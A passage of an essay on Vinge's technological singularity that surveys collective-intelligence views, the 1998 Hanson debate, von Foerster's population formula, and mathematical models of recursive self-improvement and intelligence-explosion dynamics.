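Teilhard's and Russell's versions need consciousness because they promise a higher shared awareness, but the claim about a singularity doesn't. A network that solved problems beyond any person or existing organisation, and used the results to improve itself, would transform history whether or not it felt anything. Vinge's own examples support this. Bacteria find solutions, though no one supposes that their kingdom is conscious, and he noted in 1998 that even human creativity depends largely on processes outside awareness. He also thought people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for another force of nature. "Wake up" is therefore a misleading phrase for the network route, since it suggests a sudden inner change that the argument doesn't require.

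Goals are harder to do without, because a system that improves itself needs some standard for what counts as an improvement. In his 2026 paper, Heylighen argues that living things have values because they must keep producing and repairing themselves or die. Language models do not maintain themselves in this way, so he concludes that they have no goals of their own and cannot suffer. If self-maintenance is the right test, the case for a global brain with its own goals depends on whether society maintains itself as an organism does.

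### Is "organism" only a metaphor?

Critics of the approach say that it treats a metaphor as a fact. Unlike an organism, a society has no skin, does not reproduce and consists of people who often want incompatible things. An engineer learns nothing new about traffic from comparing roads to arteries.

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) argues that society is a living system, using a definition of life that does not mention cells or DNA. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living system as autopoietic, or self-producing, meaning a network of processes that keeps making its own components. Society fits this definition because people use tools and buildings to raise more people, and people and machines make more machines. Heylighen argues that reproduction is not essential to life, since people without children are still alive. Society also does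 not need to make its own skin, because it can rely on the Earth's atmosphere and crust, as a hermit crab relies on a shell it did not make.

The definition of autopoiesis also requires closure, meaning that the system must produce all its own components. Countries and firms don't, because they import people, goods and knowledge, so Heylighen applies the term strictly only to global society. But global society also depends on things it did not make, such as fossil fuels, and he responds by allowing degrees of autopoiesis. That is reasonable, but it weakens the reply, because countries and firms then count as partly alive too, and global society is no longer a special case. Maturana and Varela would have kept the concept for biology.

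Heylighen also gives a more modest reply, that whether it is useful to treat society as a superorganism matters more than whether it strictly is one. The computer scientist Brian Gaines had named this approach the "collective stance". Such a stance has to be justified by its predictions. Heylighen's paper makes a few for the following decades, including an automated distribution network, an immune system for computers and a global consensus about values and standards. The first two have partly arrived, in automated warehouses and security software, but ordinary commercial motives explain them just as well. The consensus about values, which would be the best evidence that humanity was integrating into one system, has not appeared.

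Proving that society is an organism would not prove that it has a brain. Heylighen concedes that people are less integrated than the ants in a colony, and he compares society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone or together. Sponges and slime moulds are living things without nerve cells.

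## Society as a whole as the thing that grows: the critics of 1998

Global-brain theorists looked for signs that humanity was joining into one mind. Some of Vinge's critics thought a society could be superhuman without this, because firms and markets already do things that no person could do or fully understand. On this view, the thing to watch is the growth of the whole economy.

The critics made this case in a debate that Hanson organised in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, Heylighen and Stock as guests, but none of them sent a comment. Thirteen other people did, mostly futurists and science-fiction writers. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

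Hanson wanted everyone to concentrate on Vinge's own claims, and on 7 September he argued that the central dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would accept that superhuman AI may appear sometime in the next billion years. Vinge expected it within a few decades, followed within a few years by a world that is very hard to imagine. Hanson could find no analysis to support this. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy, and that a defence by one of his supporters should count too. After Vinge restated his position in general terms on 16 September, Hanson publicly gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

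### Firms and markets as superintelligences

Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, progress would level off once tools became too complex for their makers. Hanson accepted that each person can handle only so much complexity, but denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit. Groups already understand things that no member understands, and manage systems that no member could manage alone. Hanson even thought that the individuals of a future society might be simpler than humans.

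The first half of this is plainly true, but the claim that humanity has no limit is too strong. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred people 4,950, so the work of keeping everyone informed can grow much faster than the group. Organisations reduce this work by splitting a job into parts that people can do with little need to talk to each other, but some jobs do not split well. In Vinge's scenario, engineers never learn to manage very large software systems, and humanity as a whole does reach a limit.

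Damien Sullivan went further than Hanson in a message headed "Singularity: been there, done that". He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. The head of such a company has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of other people's earlier work.

Vinge had compared future minds to corporations that merge and split, and Sullivan thought Western economies already worked this way. He described the market as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. Large structures form in it when people need them and dissolve afterwards. His examples were the American war economy of the 1940s, the Moon landing project, and Silicon Valley companies, whose people and parts keep recombining. He concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments,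 the singularity had already happened or was under way, and that its causes were language, money, writing and law.

His best evidence was a comparison between countries. Rich countries made products that other countries could not, even when people there understood how they worked. Sullivan attributed the gap to mass literacy, reliable contracts, general trust and a working price system. People have much the same brains everywhere, so a difference in output must come from something outside the brain, which makes the comparison more informative than the airliner example. But rich countries also had more capital and better equipment, and Sullivan did not separate the effects of these from those of institutions. He expected the favourable conditions to spread only slowly, which fits badly with China's industrial growth since then.

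Sullivan thought that direct links between brains would change what it means to be human, but would change little above the level of the individual. They would cut the cost of training and perhaps make people more honest with each other, but the economy would work as before. They would not guarantee good judgement either, since the parts of a single brain are already closely linked and people still make slips of the tongue.

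This underrates speed. If brain links let a firm learn from a mistake in a day instead of a year, the process might be of the same kind as before, but each cycle would be hundreds of times shorter. Claims about a singularity are largely about such rates, and the existence of firms and markets does not show what would make growth accelerate.

### A single gain or faster growth

Hanson's main argument was that greater intelligence does not by itself make an economy grow faster. Being smarter, or thinking faster, lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, so output jumps only once. Suppose better software raises world output by 20% in an economy that grows by 4% a year. Output is then about four and a half years ahead of where it would have been, and stays ahead, but the next year's growth is 4% again.

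A steady series of such jumps would amount to faster growth, of course. The argument therefore depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier, and Hanson thought that it usually does not, because people make the easiest improvements first. He gave several examples:

- Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less to what a student can produce.
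- Factory workers get better with practice, but their improvement typically slows over time.
- Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace.
- Engineers had used computers to design chips for decades, but chips did not improve at an increasing rate. The engineers' tools got better while their design problems got harder.

The chip example is the most relevant, because chips are used to design their successors. But it can also support the opposite side, since harder design problems might have slowed progress without better tools. In that case, the feedback was strong enough to cancel a growing obstacle. The example shows only that a feedback loop need not run away.

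In his message of 7 September, Hanson added two historical objections to the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. Growth rates had risen greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although human neurons ran no faster. Computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century, but growth rates had hardly changed.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers might still have too little total power to matter. Simulations would have to pass some threshold of size and detail before they could speed up research. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, computers would account for most of the world's combined human and machine computing power within a few decades, and the ability to solve problems might then rise with it.

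Hanson found this plausible, but pointed out that it would make the economy double only about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge. It would still be a huge change, since doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, roughly nine times the rate of an economy that doubles every fifteen years.

Finney also suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and the strain between people who pushed ahead and people who held back might tear society apart. Hanson replied that people had always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long been one of the limits on growth.

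Yudkowsky rejected the economic approach entirely. On 17 September, Hanson asked him which other kinds of growth in intelligence he would accept as relevant comparisons, suggesting, among others, the evolution of life, the growth of cities, scientific progress and the way corporations adapt. Hanson described him as the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that Moravec, Drexler and others who worked on the technology agreed with him, and said that economic growth was not his concern. An AI that rewrote itself inside one laboratory would not appear in economic statistics at first, but Yudkowsky also expected it to remake the physical world. That requires production, so Hanson's questions about costs and bottlenecks eventually apply to his account too. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the disagreement in a long public debate in 2008.

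### Cooperation as a brake

More doubted that human-level AI would quickly become much smarter. He also thought that if it did, one or a few superintelligences would not change the world much, and wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of other people and companies. It would have to work mostly at the pace of slower organisations, because these would still control most of the economy. He therefore thought the effect on the world would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else.

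He cited office computers as a precedent. Businesses had used them for decades, but he thought clear productivity gains had begun to appear only in the few years before 1998, as companies redesigned their work around the machines.

For example, if researchers spend two years thinking about a new drug and eight years on trials and approval, a superintelligence that did all the thinking in an instant would only cut the total from ten years to eight. Hanson later made a similar point about technology in general, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that even a spectacular improvement in one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only a little.

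The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford put the objection in mathematical terms. Adding a "resistive term", which acts like friction, can remove any singularity from an equation, and he thought the real world always contains such a term. He also expected any group that raced ahead to keep depending on the rest of humanity for its physical security.

Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people they had left behind. If he was right, the slowdown More described would be temporary and strongest at the start, since the first automated factories would have to come from the ordinary economy, with its suppliers, permits and delays.

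Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely on its own. As knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so people specialise, and a new project may need experts from many fields. A small group can hire the experts it lacks, but then it is no longer small. Sandberg guessed that the minimum lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy, which is far larger than a single laboratory.

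He also described forces that keep other groups from falling too far behind. Scientists publish their results, so readers can use the whole field's knowledge even if they contributed little to it. Trade also helps, because customers and partners become more useful as they learn. He did not claim that these forces are always strong enough. If a group can use each advantage to get the next one before others catch up, the gap widens.

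Sandberg's limit is on the number of kinds of expertise, and he assumed that each kind requires additional people. A machine with the skills of many specialists would make that assumption false. Vinge used this point in his reply, where he proposed that one sign of an approaching singularity would be that the most effective research groups no longer suffered crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Another sign he named was lasting technological unemployment. A group with such machines might need very few people, though it would still need materials, energy and equipment.

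### The population formula that expired in November 2026

Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, distrusted all forecasts that extend a rising curve. He thought people always pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and most recently computer memory and speed. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge answered that computing is a special case because powerful hardware is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence.

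Population is the best case for Chislenko's warning, and also the best evidence that societies can speed up their own growth. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an analysis of world population in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates covering the time from the birth of Christ to 1958, and found that a short formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

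*N* = 179 billion / *T*^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *T* is the number of years left until the date when the formula makes the population infinite, which the researchers called doomsday. The best fit for that date was 2026.87, or the middle of November 2026. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that the formula gave a doubling time of five years in 2016 and about six months in late 2025.

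| Start of year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 40 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2016 | 11 | 17 | 7.5 |
| 2026 | 0.9 | about 200 | 8.3 |

For almost thirty years, the real population was slightly above the formula's prediction. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast for decades, titled a 1987 piece in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Shendruk notes that growth had already peaked in the 1960s, just after the analysis appeared.

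The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact date was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time's contemporary report, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, also explained that von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people.

Biologists usually assume that animals compete for food and space, so a larger population grows more slowly. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the formula by arguing that a population of beings who can communicate may grow faster as it gets larger, because its members form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, and each additional member makes that player stronger. This is a collective account of runaway growth in which no individual becomes more intelligent.

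To end the growth, the researchers proposed a population control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would have to cut the birth rate to about half of its 1960 level. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, therefore reads the forecast as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected society to regulate its own numbers. The loop has since stopped without a world authority to manage it. The birth rate has fallen by roughly half since 1960, mostly because families chose to have fewer children as their wealth grew.

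### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation of why population growth had accelerated for so long. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions a year. For most of history, better technology increased the population, with hardly any lasting rise in income per person, and the larger population produced still more inventions. The population's growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size, which gives nearly the same curve as von Foerster's. Kremer found that population estimates going back a million years fitted this pattern fairly well until recent times.

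A correlation over time can't show the direction of causation, because better technology also feeds more people. Kremer therefore compared regions that had lost contact with each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. Around 1500, when Europeans began to explore the world, larger regions had more advanced technology. Europe, Asia and Africa were ahead, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

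This supports Sandberg's idea that a group can be too small to keep developing on its own. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. Kremer's model also assumes that everyone is equally inventive, whatever their education or institutions, while Sullivan's comparison of countries suggests that both make a great difference.

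Kremer's result matters for Hanson's argument about one-time gains because, if growth rises with the size of the economy, a single gain in intelligence raises later growth by making the economy larger. Hanson admitted this in his 1998 comment, but answered that the same process had been going on for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect anything faster than a continuation of the historical trend. However, that trend was itself an acceleration, and Hanson soon took it more seriously.

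### Hanson's growth modes

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, June 1998) distinguished two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for spending now limits how much they invest. In a fast mode, returns would be so high that only the world's total wealth would limit investment. Historical trends suggested a change to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

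Hanson then tried another way of describing the past, in a paper whose first version he dates to 11 September 1998, in the middle of the mailing-list discussion. He used the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world production back to one million BC. Hanson (2000) announced a revised version in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, where he described economic history as a sequence of at least three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Growth within each mode is exponential, so the doubling time stays about the same. In round figures from his later work, the economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, 900 under farming and 15 under industry.

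Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's estimate that another change of the same kind would make growth between 60 and 250 times faster, with the economy doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month". These doubling times are too short for those factors, since fifteen years divided by 60 is about three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Even a doubling time of three months would be far shorter than any in economic history.

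Two earlier transitions are a very small sample, and the estimated date of a third depends heavily on the method. In his June paper, Hanson suggested it was about 150 years away. Finney summarized the September work differently, in a passage Hanson quoted on 27 September: the economy might begin doubling every two years within a few decades, with a possibly more dramatic change a few years later. Finney added that it was hard to put much trust in such forecasts without a model of why the changes happen.

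Hanson called the trend the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity, though it left a lot of uncertainty. His own explanation was that the rate at which the labour force can grow now limits the economy. Copied human minds or AIs would remove that limit, because firms could make more workers the way they make other equipment. Growing wealth could then produce more minds again, as Kremer's loop requires, even if families remained small. On this account, an economic explosion does need large numbers of artificial workers, but they need not be smarter than people.

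### What Vinge thought most likely

In the ranking he sent to the list, dated 15 September, Vinge put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, rather than defending a single great machine against these critics. He wrote that the evolution of finely distributed computer systems had impressed him a lot since 1993. IA shared third place with "Metaman", Stock's name for the global superorganism. Vinge now found Metaman much more plausible and expected it to bring a very gentle takeoff. He also recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had thought, much as Sullivan did, that this version had happened centuries ago.

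One giant AI does not appear by name among the four ranked entries. In the same message, Vinge listed AI as a mechanism with a high chance of a hard takeoff, so he had not given up the idea, but he evidently did not think it deserved its own place near the top.

This differs a good deal from the popular picture of Vinge as the prophet of one giant mind. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) helps explain that picture, because it predicts the creation of superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era without mentioning networks or groups. But Finney pointed out on the list that the vanished people in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* do not seem to have built an advanced AI. In Finney's reading, technology gave them something like telepathy, and they were joining into a group mind.

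Vinge was still far from agreeing with Hanson and Sullivan. The scenario he ranked first is distributed, but its parts are machines. It could unfold within days, too fast for firms, markets or governments to play much of a role. Only Metaman resembles a society growing by its ordinary means.

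## When feedback becomes a runaway: the mathematics

Vinge and his critics agreed that better tools help people build still better ones, but disagreed about how much each improvement would speed up the next. Several writers have modeled this feedback loop with equations, which show what separates steady growth from runaway growth.

### Computers that design faster computers

In the simplest model, computers do the research that makes computers faster. Suppose this research takes two years to double computer speed. The programs doing it then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, even though the series contains infinitely many doublings, so computer speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year.

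Yudkowsky used these figures on his 1996 web page, but the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already given the idea a fuller form. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) tracked the amount of computing power a dollar buys and the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of equal ability. With human researchers alone, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the doubling takes only two years. Cheaper computing then lets the same budget add machines faster.

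The date of the infinity depends on spending. If the yearly budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community, the equations reach infinity in just under five years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the infinity by only about 17 years, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop.

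Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely on the middle budget. The critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He thought enough new technologies were coming for several more orders of magnitude of progress, but admitted that only past performance gave any reason to expect more after that.

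In September 1998, Hanson called Yudkowsky's version the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, then compared it with the history of computing. If the pace of hardware improvement depends on all of humanity's thinking, doublings should have sped up as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change. If it depends only on the people who design hardware, doublings should have sped up as their number rose. Hanson believed they had not, though he asked the mailing list for figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

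Yudkowsky had meant the model only as an illustration. He replied the same day that it was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. The model also left out improvements in the quality of thought, which was one reason he had called it pessimistic. He still defended the general point that once technology improves the researchers, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

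Hanson's evidence is about adding researchers, while the model is about making them faster. There is no historical case of all the researchers in a field suddenly thinking twice as fast, so his objection does not refute the model. It does show that research need not speed up in proportion to effort.

Better tools may not have much effect either. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving the engineers at the chip maker Intel much faster or much slower computers. He guessed that the usual 18-month doubling time would change to perhaps 17 or 19 months, because computing speed was not what held the engineers back. For the loop to be strong, machines would have to take over the part of the work that was holding them back.

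Sullivan pointed out in 1998 that a weak feedback loop already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. He didn't see why the loop would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential."

### How strongly progress feeds back

A standard equation gives an exact answer to Sullivan's question:

increase in *A* per year = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the quantity that grows, such as computer speed, and *k* sets the initial pace. The exponent *r* measures how strongly the present level of *A* feeds back into its growth. If *r* is 0, there is no feedback and *A* rises in a straight line. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly increase, so *A* grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

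For any *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is below 1, doublings take longer and longer but never stop. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. The table shows four cases in which *A* starts at 1 and the first doubling takes two years.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | *A* after 4 years | After 10 years | After 12.6 years |
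|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 19% longer | 3.6 | 14 | about 23 |
| 1 | the same | 4 | 32 | about 78 |
| 1.25 | 16% shorter | 4.6 | about 570 | infinite |
| 2 | half as long | infinite | – | – |

Yudkowsky's and Solomonoff's models have an *r* of 2, and von Foerster's population formula has an *r* very close to 2. With an *r* of 1.25, the doublings take 2 years, 1.68 years, 1.41 years and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 12.6 years. With an *r* of 0.75, they take 2 years, 2.38 years, 2.83 years and so on, and *A* has grown only about 23-fold after 12.6 years.

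After four years, the first three rows are still close together. Someone who could measure *A* only to within 20% would have trouble telling them apart, yet one is heading for infinity and another is slowing down.

Moravec had assumed that a moderate *r* would be safe, and was surprised that setting it to 2 produced a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) then showed that any exponent *r* above 1 produces one, though values closer to 1 take longer. With an *r* of 1.01 and a first doubling that takes two years, *A* becomes infinite after about 290 years. Halfway through that time, it is about 10³⁰ times its original size. Some physical limit would surely have ended the growth by then, so in practice an *r* barely above 1 produces something much like exponential growth.

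Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that few if any writers consider infinite progress plausible. He compared the models with Newton's theory of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities where the theory stops applying, though it works very well elsewhere. Sandberg also criticised economists who choose their equations to rule out explosive growth because it seems unrealistic. A model built that way cannot be evidence that explosive growth won't happen.

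### More researchers or faster researchers

The exponent *r* combines several effects, and one of them differs between a single fast mind and a crowd. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates them with an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

increase in *A* per year = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is its productivity. The exponent *β* is above zero and represents how ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and represents duplicated effort and the cost of coordination. Ord gives no measured value for *λ*, but if it were 0.75, for illustration, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

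Researchers who think twice as fast avoid this penalty, because no one new is there to duplicate their work. But they still have to wait for their experiments. Suppose a project takes ten months, eight spent thinking and two waiting for results. Doubling the speed of thought cuts the project to six months, so the team finishes projects 1.67 times as fast, which is almost exactly the gain from doubling the staff.

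| Increase | Output with that many more researchers (*λ* = 0.75) | With researchers that much faster, no waiting | With researchers that much faster, 20% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.68 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 10 times | 5.6 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 178 | 1,000 | just under 5 |

Waiting for experiments to finish limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Adding researchers has no such limit in this equation, because they can run experiments in parallel. But a thousand times as many researchers would need a thousand times the laboratories or computers, or they would have to wait their turn. A fast mind could also use its extra time to choose better experiments or replace some of them with simulations.

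In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff also expected that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do much more than *n* times as much science. He wrote that two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, and that good communication would raise this a great deal. But people communicate mostly in words, which carry very little of what each of them knows, while the parts of a large machine would have fast and detailed access to one another. He therefore thought two experts "in the same head" would be better than two in the same room. In Ord's notation, this amounts to a *λ* above 1 for a single large mind. Solomonoff offered no evidence for it beyond the comparison with people.

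The equation becomes a loop once AI systems do the research. If *A* is the efficiency of the AI software, doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Ord shows that this turns the research equation into the simpler one above, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. The loop runs away if *λ* is larger than *β*. If *λ* is 0.75, a *β* of 0.5 gives an *r* of 1.25, and a *β* of 1 gives an *r* of 0.75.

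Suppose that *β* is 0.9. If each gain in efficiency goes into running more copies, *r* is 0.85 and progress slows down. If it goes into making the existing researchers faster, and they never have to wait, *λ* is effectively 1, *r* is 1.1 and progress runs away. If the researchers had to wait enough, running more copies would work better. Which kind of account the mathematics supports therefore depends on how much of the research consists of thinking.

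Speed and numbers can also reinforce each other. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each computer's power grows in proportion to the world's knowledge. If computers produce knowledge in proportion to their total power, and their number is fixed, knowledge grows exponentially. If their number also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the equations reach a singularity. Growth in either speed or numbers alone would not produce a singularity in this model.

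Moravec knew that such models assume too much. His first attempt let every advance multiply the effect of all the others, as a better algorithm can multiply the benefit of a denser circuit. But new knowledge also makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing store of it takes more and more computation. Hal Finney, discussing the equations on a mailing list in 1999, also expected diminishing returns, along with "friction" in coordinating ever more computers and people. Jones's *β* and *λ* quantify these two effects.

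### Growth between exponential and infinite

In the equation with a fixed *r*, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a definite date. Other equations give something in between. Kurzweil suggested one in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes. He argued that the internet's value to him rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so each doubling of users adds the same amount. Summed over all *n* users, the network's value is then proportional to *n* log *n*, well below the *n*² of Metcalfe's law.

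Ord gives a similar argument for research. Suppose that *A* is the number of AI researchers, and that each one's productivity rises slowly as the community grows, in proportion to log *A*. The yearly increase in *A* is then proportional to *A* log *A*, which produces double exponential growth, in which the number of digits keeps doubling. If *A* takes two years to go from 10 to 100, it reaches 10,000 after four years, 100 million after six and 10¹⁶ after eight. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, but *A* is still finite at any given time.

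Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth would come to look vertical but its rate would still be finite, so he did not predict a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The gap between the two kinds of growth is narrow, however. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make *A* reach infinity in finite time again. Ord explains why with a general test, which divides the climb from the present level of *A* to infinity into small steps and adds up the time each step takes at the speed *A* has reached by then. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. With *A* log *A* the total is infinite, though only just.

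Sandberg also found a weak point in Kurzweil's earlier model of double exponential growth. The model assumes that the resources devoted to computing grow at a steady exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If new knowledge also increased those resources by making the economy richer, as seems likely, the model would produce a singularity instead.

The same mathematics applies to Vinge's half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of its hardware. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and proposed it in 1998 as what analysts in 2050 might say if no singularity had happened.

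The law would prevent a mathematical singularity in this kind of loop, but the software might still improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose that steady research effort doubles hardware speed at regular intervals, as under Moore's law, and that software now supplies the effort. If the software's effectiveness is log *H*, where *H* is hardware speed, then *H* grows at a rate proportional to *H* log *H*. This is Kurzweil's double exponential again, and the software's effectiveness grows exponentially. But if hardware gets harder to improve, so that steady effort adds only a fixed amount of speed each year, *H* grows only slightly faster than linearly, and the software improves more and more slowly. Vinge's pessimistic future therefore requires hardware progress to become difficult too.

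Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and called his wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. Whether chess seems to obey the Counterpoint depends on the measure. As Ord notes, chess programs have improved by a roughly constant number of points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. Computers became exponentially faster during the same period, so the Elo ratings seem to fit the Counterpoint. Elo is logarithmic, however, and on the underlying scale, which compares players by their odds of winning, the programs have improved exponentially too.

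### The time one loop takes

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, with every tiny improvement immediately helping with the next. In practice, developers have to train a new AI system or manufacture a new chip before anyone can use it for research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

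Suppose each trip around the loop adds the square of *A*'s current level, and *A* starts at 1. With continuous feedback at the same yearly rate, *A* would become infinite after one year. If each trip takes a full year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. *A* grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period and each one adds a finite amount.

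Ord's singularity theorem states exactly when a loop with separate steps does reach infinity. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.
2. *A* eventually passes every finite level as the trips continue.

Ord names the first condition after the Greek philosopher Zeno, who divided a finite journey into infinitely many stages. It requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If successive generations take 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on, they all finish within two years. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million about 14, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

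Both conditions must hold for a singularity. In the second series, *A* could multiply by an enormous factor on every trip and still be finite on every date. In the first, adding just 1 on each trip would be enough for a singularity. The second condition can still fail if the additions shrink too quickly, as with the machine that gains 10, 5 and 2.5 points and so on, whose total gain never reaches 20.

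Yudkowsky's series of doublings satisfies both conditions because the time per doubling keeps halving. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four would still take two years, one year, six months and three months, and the fifth would end at year four with computers 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on there would be four doublings a year, so speed would grow 16-fold annually but would never become infinite in a finite time.

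Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is very likely. Redesigning a chip-printing technology can take decades, and improving the initial training of a large model takes months. Changing the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take only seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements while the rest stayed the same.

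He describes a plausible course of events. Progress is exponential while humans do the research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before, and it finally levels off near a ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the highest possible intelligence, for example because one kind of chip or neural network has reached its limits, or because data on some subjects is missing.

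Faster minds shorten each trip around the feedback loop, whereas more minds mainly increase what each trip achieves, except where they can divide the work. Engelbart's organisations and Heylighen's global brain cannot have a finite-time singularity, because people need time to learn each improvement. An AI system that needs months of training cannot have one either, so the practical difference between the individual and collective accounts is how short a trip can be in each.

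A model of cities that Sandberg surveys applies the same idea to a collective. The physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues found that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, which gives their growth equation an exponent above 1. In their model, a growing city would grow to infinite size if resources allowed, but it runs short of them first and starts to collapse. A major innovation can reset the process, but each one must come sooner than the last to avoid collapse. West's group did not think that cities could reach the singularity itself.

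### Does computing power limit the loop?

Waiting for experiments is a special problem in AI research because many experiments involve training a model, which takes a great deal of computing power. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might still have enough computing power for only a hundred large experiments a month. Its progress would then depend on whether better thinking can make up for the shortage of experiments.

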